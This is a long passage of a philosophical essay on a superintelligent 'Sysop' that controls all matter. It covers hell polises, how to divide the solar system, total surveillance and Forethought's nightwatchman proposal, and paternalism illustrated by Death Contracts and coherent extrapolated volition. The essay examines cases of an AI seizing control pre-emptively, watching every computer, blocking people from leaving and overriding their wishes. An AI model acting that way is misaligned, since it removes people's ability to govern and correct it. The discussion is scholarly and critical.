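Anders Sandberg (2001), in *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots*, questioned whether any technology would be so instantly and thoroughly devastating that only a Sysop could deal with it. He imagined a constantly changing society in which disasters happen and countermeasures emerge. Brian Atkins (2001) replied that he would dislike even a small catastrophe that killed 100,000 people. He added that humanity's survival of the nuclear age so far doesn't show that it would survive six billion individuals with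 far greater powers. Atkins is right about the nuclear case, since only a few governments have ever controlled those weapons. But a catastrophe that kills 100,000 people is an argument for better policing, and giving one system control of every atom would need a much stronger justification.

The answer may also depend on distance. Light takes about four hours to travel from the Sun to Neptune and more than four years to reach the nearest other star. An attack that would succeed between neighbouring polises might fail between stars, where the defender has years to prepare and the attacker must carry everything it needs.

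### The hell polis

If defence beats offence, the deck-of-cards argument loses most of its force. But Yudkowsky thought that impregnable defences would create an even worse moral problem. The ruling class of one polis could create trillions of conscious victims and torture them, and nobody outside could break in to stop it. He called this a "hell polis". The worst case might therefore be an evil solipsist who threatens no other polis.

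| | Many independent worlds | One Sysop |
|---|---|---|
| Attack wins | An aggressor eventually conquers the others | Everything depends on one design |
| Defence wins | Most worlds are safe, but nobody can rescue the victims in a hell polis | Everything depends on one design |

The hell polis is possible only if software can suffer and at least one ruler would want to cause that suffering or wouldn't care. The second condition is easy to believe if there are enough polises. A libertarian might accept interference across a border in this case because the victims are people and someone is using force on them. Stopping the ruler is no more an invasion of freedom than pulling an attacker off a stranger.

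In *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term consequences of AI, extends the argument from the solar system to the whole reachable universe. It grants that a star system might be able to defend itself against its neighbours, but argues that a single rogue system could still harm the others in three ways. It could race to seize unclaimed resources and burn up much of their value. It could create suffering on an astronomical scale. Or, if physics permits, it could trigger "vacuum decay", a change in the basic state of space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy every particle it reached. Defences would not stop vacuum decay, and no court could punish whoever caused it. Forethought considers at least one such disaster statistically inevitable when billions of galaxies, each with millions of inhabited systems, slowly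 diverge in culture.

That number depends on humanity spreading across billions of galaxies, and physicists don't know whether anyone could cause vacuum decay. The hell polis argument needs neither assumption. It is the better argument for a single authority because it applies even if every polis's defenses hold.

If defence beats offence, a Sysop also faces a deadline, because it can't break into places that are already fortified. It would have to take control before anyone else had built such defences, when nobody had yet created a hell polis and most of the people it restrained had done nothing wrong.

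### A six-billionth of the solar system

Everyone who accepted the Sysop's offer would receive a six-billionth share of the solar system, since the world had about six billion people in 2001. Money would make no difference, because a superintelligence with nanotechnology "doesn't care how many green pieces of paper you own."

By mass, such a share is about 3.3 × 10²⁰ kilograms, roughly a third of the dwarf planet Ceres. Nearly all of it would be hot gas, since the Sun contains more than 99 per cent of the solar system's mass. Yudkowsky also suggested that it would be fair to let the people who stayed on Earth keep the planet if they made up at least as large a fraction of humanity as the Earth does of the solar system's mass. That fraction is about three millionths, so 18,000 people would be enough. If the division left out the Sun, it would take about 13 million. Somebody has to decide whether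 to divide mass, energy, computing power or living space, and the result depends heavily on that choice.

Copying creates another problem, because a mind made of software can duplicate itself in moments. If the Sysop redivided the solar system each time a new citizen appeared, one person could double himself 33 times and produce about 8.6 billion copies. Together they would outnumber everyone else and own nearly 60 per cent of the solar system.

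Yudkowsky proposed dividing the available mass once, among the people alive at the time, and tracking ownership from then on. Anyone who wanted to create a new citizen would have to hand over at least one "Minimum Living Space". This might be enough computing power for the newcomer to think at full speed and keep forming memories until the end of the universe, or at least until mining probes returned from Alpha Centauri. A person could still make copies of himself, but if his share is S and the minimum is m, it could support at most S/m citizens, including him. Yudkowsky added that new computing power might be so plentiful that nobody would need the rule.

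The requirement restricts people who have coerced nobody. A couple who have spent their share on an enormous garden are not allowed to have a child, even if they would love the child and the child would be glad to exist. This is reasonable, because a child shouldn't start life without enough to live on. But that is a duty parents owe their children, and it doesn't follow from a ban on force.

The "illegal operation" error depends on this division. If two people send machines to mine the same asteroid, neither has touched the other. The Sysop could stop one of them, stop both, or let the stronger machines push the weaker ones off, but each choice assumes an answer about who owns the asteroid. Similarly, if a man builds a huge mirror out of his own matter and it leaves your garden in permanent shade, whether he has harmed you depends on whether your share includes the sunlight. This is the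 problem of the disputed lawn again, and the Sysop has to settle it for every atom before it can enforce anything. Yudkowsky's short list of violations included murder and using more than one's share, and nobody can break the second rule until shares exist.

Unlike a rule that whoever gets there first keeps what he finds, equal shares give people no reason to race, which avoids much of the waste that worries Forethought. But they also set aside every existing title to land, including those acquired honestly. Nozick judged holdings by how people had acquired them, and he would have asked why a farmer's title to his field should be ignored.

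In *Sysop vs. Liberty*, Gordon Worley (2001) objected that the Sysop would tell him what he couldn't do with his own computer, built by his own tiny machines. He thought that most of history's problems came from people trying to control resources that didn't belong to them, and he would rather live free at the risk of destruction than safe in a cage. Worley assumed that the machines and the computer were his. But they would be made of matter from the solar system, and without an agreed division of that matter, his computer's share belongs to him only if someone has already settled the question in his favour.

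### Leaving for good

Yudkowsky's standing challenge to critics like Worley was to name one concrete thing they should be able to do that a Sysop would prevent. He maintained that "No decrement of freedom is involved."

This argument depends on the word "should". The man with the laser wants to do something that he shouldn't be able to do, so stopping him doesn't count as a loss of freedom. This is the rights-based definition of freedom that Cohen objected to. Two years earlier, in a message on mind control (1999), Yudkowsky had used a plainer definition, writing that people whom a government jails to prevent them from acting are no longer free. By that definition, the Sysop takes some freedom from the man with the laser, and the proper defence of doing so is that he ought to lose it.

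Jim Fehlinger (2001), in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, reasoned that to prevent conspiracies, a Sysop must be able to outthink any group of its clients, so it must keep growing as they become more intelligent, perhaps forever. Over that time it might change in ways nobody had foreseen. He therefore asked whether a person could split off their own universe and irrevocably leave the Sysop and everyone else behind, whether that person could take a friend along, and whether all the clients could unanimously decide to abandon the Sysop.

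Yudkowsky's reply to Fehlinger dealt mainly with the possibility of breakdown. He argued that nobody would program an AI to remain a Sysop. The Sysop would be a Friendly superintelligence that had decided this was the best way to help people, and it would stop if circumstances proved it wrong. People could then leave in their lifeboats, free of any Sysop. Torture and child abuse might return to the universe, but the alternative in this hypothetical was extinction. He quoted Fehlinger's three questions at the end of his message and wrote nothing beneath them.

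Corwin had earlier asked why he couldn't simply run away, and Yudkowsky replied by asking what he would use for a starship. All the matter in the solar system would be "SysopMatter", under the Sysop's control whether or not anyone noticed. So would the ship and anything its passengers built at the other end, so the rule against harming others would still apply however far they went. Unmodified human bodies could perhaps be free of SysopMatter.

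The Sysop would restrict leaving because of cases like the hell polis, since someone who got away completely could create victims where nobody could reach them. But most people who want to leave have no such plan, and the Sysop would be restricting all of them because of what a few might do. Rothbard objected to this kind of advance coercion in Nozick's agency, and here no amount of compensation would give the traveller what he asked for.

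The rule is harder to apply in some of Fehlinger's three cases than in others. A man who leaves alone could harm only minds he later creates. Two friends who leave together could harm each other, but both have accepted that risk. If everyone leaves together, the Sysop has no one left to protect, and the only reason to stop them is the welfare of people who don't exist yet. The Sysop would overrule every living person if it refused this third request, and would risk a hell polis if it agreed. The narrow rule against harming others doesn't settle the choice, because it doesn't specify how much danger to future people would justify stopping the present ones from leaving.

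Forethought's proposal would also prevent people from escaping oversight by leaving the solar system. Every probe that left would have to carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman", named after Nozick's minimal state. The nightwatchman would keep an unbeatable advantage over everyone in the new colony and let no further probe depart without a copy of itself. Forethought imagines that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the galaxies have drifted so far apart that nothing done in one can affect another. That would leave the victims of any later hell polis without protection.

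### What the Sysop has to watch

To show the "illegal operation" error in time, the Sysop has to recognise the laser while the man is still building it. Yudkowsky expected the Sysop to be present even on an Earth whose inhabitants had rejected advanced technology, to prevent any of them from using a home computer to create an AI capable of suffering. He hoped that this presence would be "utterly unobtrusive", though the Sysop would still need to know what was running on every computer.

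The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the general case for such surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but there may be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. In one of his examples, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from simple materials. Millions of people could then destroy a city, and some of them would want to. Bostrom argued that a civilisation in that position would need policing reliable enough to stop nearly every attempt in advance, and that some black balls would also require effective global governance. He illustrated this policing with a world in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, while software looks for suspicious activity and alerts human officers. He did not propose building this now, and he acknowledged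 the danger of tyranny.

Yudkowsky's deck and Bostrom's urn have the same structure, except that the deck produces dangerous agents and the urn produces dangerous inventions. In both cases, punishment comes too late, so someone has to watch people who are probably innocent. The evidence that the urn contains a black ball is indirect. Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) opens with a passage about why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. That absence is consistent with all of them destroying themselves, but also with humanity being one of the first to appear.

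In 2001, Sandberg raised two technical objections to total surveillance. He argued that some threats are probably undecidable, meaning that no finite amount of computing can determine whether they are dangerous. A Sysop would have to either allow them or confine everyone to technology it can check. He also argued that the Sysop would have to handle about as much information as the society it watched. As the society became more complex, the Sysop would have to grow to keep ahead, until the system was spending most of its resources on monitoring itself.

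Atkins replied that the Sysop could find out what anything it encountered did by running it inside itself. The Sysop would need to be only as intelligent as the most intelligent entity in its territory, because it could store what it learned about each new thing and send copies of itself wherever people went. He expected the overhead to remain a fairly stable part of the background, like electricity or government.

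The Sysop can reuse stored results for things that repeat, so a million copies of the same engine need only one inspection. But the minds it most needs to understand keep learning and are never quite the same twice. Running a program also shows only what it has done so far, not what it will do next year. The hell polis is a worse problem, because if the Sysop runs a program in full to find out whether it contains tortured minds, the test itself tortures them. It would have to find out from the code instead, which Sandberg argues is impossible for some programs.

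A Sysop could still do quite well without settling every case. It could let programs run under observation and stop them when something went wrong, as it does with the knife, or it could ban the small number of programs it couldn't understand. The first policy lets some victims suffer briefly. The second restricts the freedom of people who may be doing no harm, and the number of banned programs may grow as minds become more complicated.

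Forethought would limit surveillance to preventing very serious harms. It thinks the nightwatchman might need to monitor every large industrial facility in a star system and audit how people use their computing resources, while otherwise letting the inhabitants govern themselves. It accepts that this would be incompatible with some conceptions of freedom and privacy. It also warns that if all the nightwatchmen were identical, one bug would endanger every colony, but using more designs would increase the chance that at least one was defective.

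Forethought says that no present government should have such power, because surveillance built to find terrorists can also find dissidents. It supports the nightwatchman only with a strong guarantee that the system would enforce nothing beyond the narrow code, and would probably oppose its own proposal without one. Nobody can yet give that guarantee for any advanced AI, which for now is a reason against building a nightwatchman.

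### Who decides what is safe

Jeff Bone (2001), in *Re: Sysop yet again*, objected to the idea of safety. He recalled an actuary's estimate that even if nobody died of disease, old age or violence, accidents would limit the average life to about 600 years. A Sysop meant to keep people safe would have to deal with accidents as well as enemies, and some risk would always remain. People also disagree about how much risk is worth removing. Someone who keeps a backup of his mind may not care much about losing a body. Bone concluded that "safe" is a subjective value judgement, and that asking an immensely powerful system to provide safety might be dangerous.

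Atkins thought that in a hopeless situation the Sysop would tell the people affected and let them decide what to do. This works for risks that people take with their own lives, such as climbing a mountain when they know the odds, but not when one person's choice endangers others. Bone's list of possible disasters included a physics experiment that destroys the vacuum. Suppose the experimenter puts the chance of this at one in a trillion and considers that safe, while his neighbour wants no chance at all. The Sysop has to side with one of them, so it faces Zwolinski's question about risk even if it never tries to prevent accidents.

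Yudkowsky didn't think that programmers should make such decisions. *Creating Friendly AI* leaves it to the Friendly AI to decide, based on the likely consequences, whether to have a Sysop at all. He wrote that his reason for expecting a Sysop would disappear if someone showed that neither the deck of cards nor the hell polis was a real problem. He listed other claims that would count against a Sysop if they were true, such as that no single entity can be trusted with power, or that the frustration of people who hate Sysops would outweigh that of people in hell polises. He called these factual statements, and most do depend partly on facts. But another claim on his list, that it is wrong to impose any one moral rule on everybody, looks like a matter of moral disagreement that no experiment would settle.

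Yudkowsky (2001) insisted in a December message, *Re: The Politics of Dancing*, that the scenario was a prediction, not a decision. Its purpose was to show that the danger of war between superhuman beings had at least one solution. He also claimed that a machine's motives could protect people as reliably as physical law. In another message that day, he told readers to "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked" because too many people insisted on seeing the Sysop as a tribal chief who hands out favours. He had given up on explaining the idea but hadn't conceded that it was wrong.

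Seven years later, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky (2008) explicitly rejected building a political doctrine into an AI. He wrote that responsible programmers would not give an AI a collection of values they happened to like, "like libertarianism or socialism". They should derive its values from what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, a method he called coherent extrapolated volition. He was strongly individualistic and personally hoped for a superintelligence that would set up better rules, fade into the background and finally vanish when people no longer needed it, but he said he was barred from programming that hope into the machine. If humanity's considered wishes favoured more or less protection than the Sysop offered, the AI would have to follow them.

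The economist Robin Hanson, to whom Yudkowsky was replying, objected in the comments that an AI built to follow other people's considered wishes would still be acting on a value its builders had chosen, and that many people would regard the attempt to put it in charge of the world as an act of war. Yudkowsky answered that someone who voluntarily splits a pie into three fair shares is not on the same moral level as someone who seizes all of it. That is true, but someone who splits a pie fairly has still taken charge of it, and Hanson objected to the builders taking charge without anyone's agreement.

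## Death contracts and dangerous offers: when protection conflicts with a person's own wishes

Roger Williams wrote the novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* in 1994 and published it online in 2002. In it, a computer called Prime Intellect controls all matter, much like the Sysop. Its designer, Lawrence, gave it Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, so it may not harm a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Lawrence did not foresee how much harm the computer would detect, or how far it would go to prevent that harm. Prime Intellect makes everyone immortal and grants nearly every wish, but it also destroys distant alien life that might one day threaten people. Caroline, whom it saved from her deathbed, finds her new life meaningless. She takes up "death jockeying", a sport whose players die painfully and elaborately before the computer restores them.

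Prime Intellect accepts "Death Contracts", in which a player tells it not to intervene until the moment of death, however much she begs in the meantime. Its laws seem to require it to rescue her at the first injury, but it interprets them as permitting temporary harm that someone has chosen. Nobody can use a contract to die permanently, but the contracts can still do lasting damage. Caroline uses one to take revenge on an old enemy, whom she tricks into torturing herself to the point of psychosis.

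A signer who screams for help has an earlier wish, recorded in the contract, and a present wish that contradicts it. Her extrapolated preference, what she would want with more knowledge and better reasoning, may match either wish or neither. Caroline's victim would presumably never have signed if she had understood what was coming. A non-coercion rule forbids a governor from forcing people against their will, but it doesn't settle which of these wishes counts as a person's will.

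The conflict also arises in less gruesome cases. Suppose that in January Martin asks the governor to keep him from a drug for a year, by force if necessary. In March he begs for the drug, and a dealer is coming to sell it to him. If the governor stops the sale, it uses force on two people who have attacked nobody. If it stands aside, it fails Martin, who asked for help in January because he expected to beg later.

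### Held to the request

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may force a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, never just for his own good. But he opposed letting people sell themselves into slavery. He reasoned that we leave a man's choices to him out of respect for his freedom, which this choice would end for good. Martin gives up only access to one drug for twelve months, which is much less. Still, Mill doubted that any agreement, except perhaps one about money, should rule out withdrawal entirely, so he might have released Martin in March anyway.

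Nozick thought that a free system would let someone sell himself into slavery, because a person's rights are his own to give up. On that view, Martin waived his right against interference in January, so the governor may hold him to the waiver in March by restraining him, just as it may hold someone to the sale of a car he now misses. But the dealer has waived nothing, so the governor needs some other reason to stop the dealer from knocking on Martin's door.

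In *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982), Rothbard argued that a man cannot sell himself as he would a car, because he cannot transfer control over his own mind and body to someone else. Nobody has to enforce the contract while the "slave" obeys willingly, but if he stops, he still has a will of his own, and a master who makes him obey is using force on him. Rothbard concluded that the slave had only made a promise, and that nobody may enforce a mere promise. But he held that if the master paid $1 million for a lifetime of obedience, a slave who quits has to give the money back, like the jeweller who took payment for a ring he didn't have.

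By this reasoning, the governor could not restrain Martin in March, but it could take his money. In January he could deposit $10,000 on the condition that he loses it if he takes the drug before the year ends. That might deter him on an ordinary evening, but on a bad one he might take the drug anyway and lose his savings as well.

Martin could also buy a safe with a timer and lock his own supply inside until December. If he changes his mind in March and can't open it, nobody is coercing him, because he restricted himself with his own property. If he asked the governor only not to open the safe, it could agree without claiming any power over his will. But the safe doesn't prevent him from buying more from a dealer. For that, he needs someone who will physically stop him, and Rothbard's objection applies again.

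In *Harm to Self* (1986), the philosopher Joel Feinberg defended soft paternalism, the view that the state may stop a person from harming himself only if his choice is substantially non-voluntary, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. Ignorance, pressure, intoxication and violent emotion all make a choice less voluntary. The more dangerous and irreversible the harm, the more voluntary the choice has to be, so a slavery contract would have to pass an extremely strict test. Feinberg thought the state might reasonably refuse to enforce any such contract, because it could so rarely be sure that the seller's choice was voluntary enough. That reason might not apply to a governor able to inspect the seller's brain.

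In "Legal Paternalism" (1971), Feinberg imagined patients who ask a doctor for a harmful drug. If a patient wrongly believes the drug is safe, the doctor can refuse without opposing anything the patient really wants. If a patient says he wants the injury, the doctor has reason to suspect that something is wrong with the patient and to investigate. The hardest case is a patient who knows the danger and considers the pleasure worth it. If he is calm and well informed, soft paternalism gives the doctor no ground for overruling him.

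Martin knows what the drug does, but in March he asks for it in the middle of a craving, so Feinberg's test favours his calmer request in January. His March request would be the more voluntary one if his wife had threatened to leave him on New Year's Eve unless he signed, and if by March he had thought about it for weeks and decided, without any craving, that he preferred his old life.

The test relies on a list of things that make a choice less voluntary, which can conceal a judgement about what people ought to want. A craving for a drug and a longing for a child can both be intense, yet few people would call the decision to have a child involuntary. If the governor treated strong desires as impairments only when it disapproved of their objects, it would be overruling people for their own good while claiming only to check that their choices were voluntary.

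Martin also can't plan for everything that might happen in a year. He might develop a painful illness for which the drug is the best treatment. In John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age* (2002), people deal with this problem by signing "Werewolf Contracts". The signer appoints a guardian who may use force to keep him from addictions and other changes he might make to his own mind. The guardian decides only after seeing what has happened, so nobody has to list every possible emergency in advance.

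Yudkowsky discussed the novel in 2008, and one reader defended these contracts. The reader said that his rationality varied, so in a long enough life it would almost certainly fall far below today's level for at least an hour, and he would happily give up some freedom for protection during that hour. Yudkowsky asked what entitles a past self to rule a future one, and whether a Christian could authorise his church to convert him back if he ever lost his faith. A law that allowed Martin's contract but not the Christian's would depend on a view about which states of mind are good, and Yudkowsky thought someone would then ask why the law didn't ban the bad ones directly.

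A partial answer is for the governor to enforce short contracts and refuse permanent ones, which it could do without deciding whether faith is better than doubt. Martin's contract ends in December, when he can reconsider everything, including whether to sign again. The Christian's contract has no end date, and if he came to regret it, the church would have the right to change his mind back.

### Offers people might regret

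In The Golden Age, superintelligent machines called Sophotechs will sell people almost anything they ask for, including alterations to their own brains, and one moment of weakness can ruin a life. Phaethon, the hero, is too proud to sign a Werewolf Contract, so he has to resist these temptations for as long as he lives. Yudkowsky argued that the extra options, which he called "devil's offers", harm Phaethon. He thought that giving people powers beyond their own did not always help them.

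This was a change of mind for Yudkowsky, since the Sysop would have made people superintelligent on request. In 2008 he wrote that he had once favoured a system much like the one in the novel, partly because it was easy to persuade other people to accept it. He had been more comfortable telling them that a superintelligence would surely respect their decisions.

His alternative was to let people ruin themselves only through their own abilities. Someone who wanted to stimulate the pleasure centres of his brain would have to study neuroscience and build the instruments himself, and he might become clever enough along the way to decide against it. The more dangerous the change, the less help he would get. A governor might even ban standard textbooks in some fields so that people had to make the discoveries themselves.

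Several readers doubted that this would work. One pointed out that people without textbooks can't learn from other people's mistakes. Another thought that being able to create a power from scratch was weak evidence that someone would use it well. If Martin were a chemist, he could make the drug in an afternoon, and his training would do nothing for his craving.

A delay might protect Martin better. One reader proposed that anyone making a dangerous choice should have to spend ten continuous hours on it without changing his mind. Another recalled that Windows XP cancelled a new screen resolution after a few seconds unless the user confirmed it. But this kind of trial doesn't work for changes to what a person wants, because the changed person decides whether to keep the change. Once Martin has taken the drug, he may well confirm that he wants more. A delay before the first dose avoids that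 problem. If the governor released the drug only after Martin had asked for it on seven consecutive days, a single bad night would not be enough to get it. Feinberg's view would allow this too, since the governor would be using the delay to find out how voluntary the choice was.

Yudkowsky thought that declining to offer someone a dangerous power was very different from forbidding him to use one he had acquired for himself, and he placed a ban on selling such powers somewhere in between. The non-coercion rule has no middle category. It would let a governor withhold its own devil's offers but not ban anyone else's. Declining to make the drug for Martin takes nothing from him, but stopping a willing dealer interferes with both of them, and taking away a textbook interferes with a willing reader. In the Sysop's world this distinction would nearly disappear, because a system that controls all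 matter can block every other supplier by declining to help.

Yudkowsky used gravity to explain why a superintelligence's refusal need not be tyranny. Gravity keeps people from floating off into space and dying whether or not they want to, and nobody calls it a tyrant. But nobody can reason with gravity or appeal against it, and it has no policy to change. Martin is asking a system that understands him and could easily say yes, so he can reasonably want an explanation when it refuses.

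### Advice with the choice left open

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, co-author of *Nudge*, would let Martin decide but give him better advice. His *Paternalism after behavioral economics* (2026) describes a dispute over what to do about the many ways people fall short of perfect rationality. Coercive paternalists see these failings as a reason for mandates and bans. Libertarian paternalists prefer "nudges", such as warnings, reminders and automatic enrolment, which leave people free to choose otherwise. Antipaternalists reject both conclusions.

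Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, extends libertarian paternalism to "choice engines", AI systems that help people choose among products or courses of action. They would supply missing information and correct biases that lead people to harm their future selves (he calls these harms "internalities"). Because people care about different things, he wants the engines to adapt to each user and leave people largely free to choose. He also warns that self-interested operators could use them to exploit or manipulate people, and thinks the law has to guard against this.

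Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a critique of Sunstein's proposal, gives the example of someone who eats sensibly all day and loses control at ten in the evening. A choice engine could leave him alone at lunch and rearrange the menu at night without removing any dishes. It might remind Martin that he has asked for the drug on four other evenings and was glad the next morning that he hadn't taken it. It might also put a clinic at the top of his screen and leave the dealer's number at the bottom.

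This coerces nobody, but it isn't what Martin asked for. In January he wanted the choice taken away because he didn't trust himself with it. A choice engine that always leaves the choice open treats his request as information about his preferences, not as an instruction. It could offer him a binding agreement as one of the options, but then someone would have to enforce it in March.

*Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2025) also suggests that choice engines might "nudge or require" consumers to take account of the costs they impose on others. A requirement goes beyond advice, but if Martin drives after taking the drug, for instance, a governor could defend one as a way to protect other people from a crash, without making any claim about what he really wants.

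The Cosmos Institute accepts that these systems may work but worries about their effect on the people who use them. It says Sunstein reads Mill as arguing that people should choose for themselves because they know their own circumstances best. An AI that knew those circumstances better would weaken that argument. But Mill also thought that judgement, like a muscle, develops through use. Someone who accepts good advice about every important decision for ten years may still be free to refuse it but no longer able to tell when she should.

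The critique cites a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues, in which high-school students who practised with ChatGPT scored 48 per cent higher on the practice problems but 17 per cent lower on a later exam without it. This supports the worry about lost skills, but students largely avoided the loss when they used a version designed to give hints instead of answers. The damage seems to depend on how the system helps. If a governor keeps every dealer away for a year, Martin might be no better at refusing than he was in January. If it helps him practise refusing, he might be better prepared for the following year.

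A further objection concerns who decides what an unbiased person would choose. Martin's desire for pleasure tonight may be a bias he would want corrected, or he may simply value that pleasure more than the governor does. To tell the difference, a choice engine needs a way to work out what he would want if he were thinking clearly.

### What Martin would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed basing a superintelligence's goals on that kind of calculation. In its simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his "volition", what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was, is to take box B. Mill had accepted something similar. He thought an official could pull a man back from an unsafe bridge without infringing his liberty if there was no time to warn him, because the man did not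 want to fall into the river.

Besides correcting factual mistakes, the calculation estimates what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had matured together. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but claims to be protecting others. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his decision if he hated Steve less. Yudkowsky would therefore exclude the killing from Fred's volition. Martin's craving could be a similar case if he wishes in his calmer moments that he didn't have it.

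Three quantities measure how far such a calculation can be trusted:

| Term | What it measures | Martin in March |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | How unpredictable the extrapolated wish is | In half of his likely futures he is glad that the governor refused him, and in half he resents it |
| Muddle | How far the person's wishes contradict one another | He is furious if the governor refuses, and equally furious afterwards if it gives in |
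| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now | Short if he would agree after a night's sleep, and long if he would find it incomprehensible |

If spread and muddle are too great, a young AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut itself down safely, rather than guess. Yudkowsky also proposed that the AI should need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. For example, if humanity's distant descendants would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, that might not be a reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but it would probably be a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

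This caution would keep a governor from turning Martin into a chess player on the grounds that his wiser self might enjoy chess. It would not help him get the drug, because refusing him the drug is a form of prevention. Negative liberty is freedom from this kind of prevention, so a governor that only ever blocked people could still leave them with very little of it. Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky reclassified the caution as an optional extra, because it might make the programmers' first design too hard to replace.

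### In the name of the real self

In his 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty", the philosopher Isaiah Berlin described the idea that a person has a "real", rational self and an everyday self full of passions and mistakes. Rulers who claim to know what the real self wants can then ignore what people say they want, and oppress them in the name of the people's real selves. Berlin allowed that it might sometimes be right to force someone for his own good. He objected to the further claim that this isn't force, because the person's real self has agreed to it.

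A governor could accept Berlin's distinction and still restrain Martin, but it would have to admit that it was coercing him and justify the coercion by the danger or by his request in January. It could not claim that he was as free as before on the grounds that a wiser Martin would have refused the drug.

Yudkowsky saw much the same danger in ordinary life as Berlin did, though he did not mention him. He thought people are bad at predicting what their friends would want and too fond of interfering, so if Fred says, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree", his friends should accept his answer. He also thought no one should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky did not extend this rule to a superintelligence. He thought that if a genie warns Fred that his wish will kill him and then grants it because Fred insists, whoever gave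 Fred the genie has done something close to murder.

His main defence of treating an AI differently is that Fred's volition is a fact about Fred. The calculation must start from what Fred knows and values today, whereas a politician can attribute anything he likes to the real Fred. This is a fair reply when the extrapolation is short. If the governor predicts that Martin will be grateful tomorrow morning, he can tell it tomorrow whether it was right, and a governor that was often wrong should stop relying on such predictions. But nobody can check what Martin would want after centuries of growth he will never go through. Even his gratitude in December would be uncertain evidence, because a year under the governor's control might have taught him to approve of it.

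Yudkowsky would also have made the reasoning harder to check. He thought people might be worse off if the AI argued with them or even showed them how it had reached its conclusions, since they ought to work out their own philosophies. He called it silly and dangerous for someone to argue against their own extrapolated volition. One possible safeguard was a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would approve or reject the predicted outcome before the system took effect. Everyone else would have to live with the result without seeing the reasons for it. He said the system would have no moral authority and nobody would have to agree with it, so Martin could keep his opinion about the drug but still would not be given it.

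In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), Bill Hibbard questioned whether there would be a definite collective wish for a machine to find. He pointed out that a prediction of the future is a range of possibilities with different probabilities, and that there may be no single collective wish that holds across all of them. He also thought the theory was inconsistent about how a machine would recognise what people want. Its objection to proposals based on human happiness was that a machine might fill the universe with tiny smiley faces, yet it assumed that its own system would recognise a human scream.

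The 2004 essay already replies to the first objection by allowing that humanity may not want anything coherent, in which case the project should fail safely. Yudkowsky expected more agreement than there seems to be now, because many disputes depend on mistakes of fact, and because hatreds tend to cancel out while kindness adds up. There is little evidence for this hope, and two peoples who stopped hating each other could still both want the same city. Hibbard was also right that a safe failure wouldn't prevent anyone else from building a superintelligence by another method.

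His point about smiley faces is weaker. A machine may be able to tell a real smile from a drawing and still have a goal that drawings satisfy, so improving its perception would not necessarily fix its goal.

Hibbard also objected to calculating a "final" volition in advance and preferred continuing interaction between people and the superintelligence. His complaint about finality is partly mistaken, because the essay presents its method as a starting point that people could replace and that might eventually give way to direct voting. But continuing interaction would help Martin in a way that a single calculation might not. If he developed a painful illness in February, the governor could ask him again and take the illness into account. If it asked on the worst night in March, though, it would still have to decide how much his answer should count.

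Hibbard's alternative was a machine that learns to produce long-term human happiness, giving heavy weight to the future. Such a machine would probably also refuse Martin the drug, whether or not he had ever asked it to, because the drug makes people unhappy in the long run.

### One volition or many

Coherent extrapolated volition would combine the extrapolated wishes of all humanity, taking account of their strength and consistency, rather than act on Martin's alone. A strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky hoped the result would be a small set of background rules that left people to run their own lives. Those rules might determine whether anyone could make a contract like Martin's.

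One reader asked why each person shouldn't have a separate volition with power only over himself. Yudkowsky gave infants as one reason. A six-month-old may have no wish, even an extrapolated one, to become a human adult, so a system that strictly followed each individual's volition might turn babies into something their parents would find horrifying. The same problem arises for people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease, whose volitions may not include what others would call rescue.

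Yudkowsky argued that people under a collective system could vote to give everyone an individual volition, whereas an individual system could never change the basic rules for everyone. A libertarian reader remained uncomfortable because a collective system could coerce people who had harmed nobody, and said that libertarianism meant not imposing one's will on others. Yudkowsky answered that the reader should go one step further and refuse to impose libertarianism on humankind. He admitted that if libertarianism was correct, he was wrong to design a system that allowed coercion at all. He also accepted that 80 per cent of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent, but said that ruling this out in advance would amount to taking over the world.

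That possibility weakens his argument about keeping options open. Once the 80 per cent had disenfranchised the rest, the 20 per cent could not vote to reverse it, so a collective system keeps options open only for those who can still vote. An individual system could also let willing adults pool their decisions later, although that would not solve the problem of infants.

A collective system also considers people's wishes about each other's lives. Even after extrapolation, Martin's neighbours might still believe that nobody should ever take the drug. The system would count their wish along with his, and could keep the drug from him even after his own year was over.

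## Sen's two readers: when people have preferences about one another's lives

Martin's neighbours want nobody ever to take the drug. This is a nosy preference, a preference about how other people live their own lives. A governor might hope to act on people's wishes whenever they all agree, and otherwise to leave each person's private life alone. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, the economist Amartya Sen (1970) proved that no rule can always do both, even if only two people have a private life and each has only one private choice. He started from a common complaint about majority voting, which is that society should let you have pink walls or sleep on your back, however many people would prefer otherwise.

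### One copy of a book

Sen imagined a prude, a lewd reader and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that British prosecutors had tried to suppress as obscene in 1960. There are three possibilities:

- x: only the prude reads it.
- y: only the lewd reader reads it.
- z: nobody reads it.

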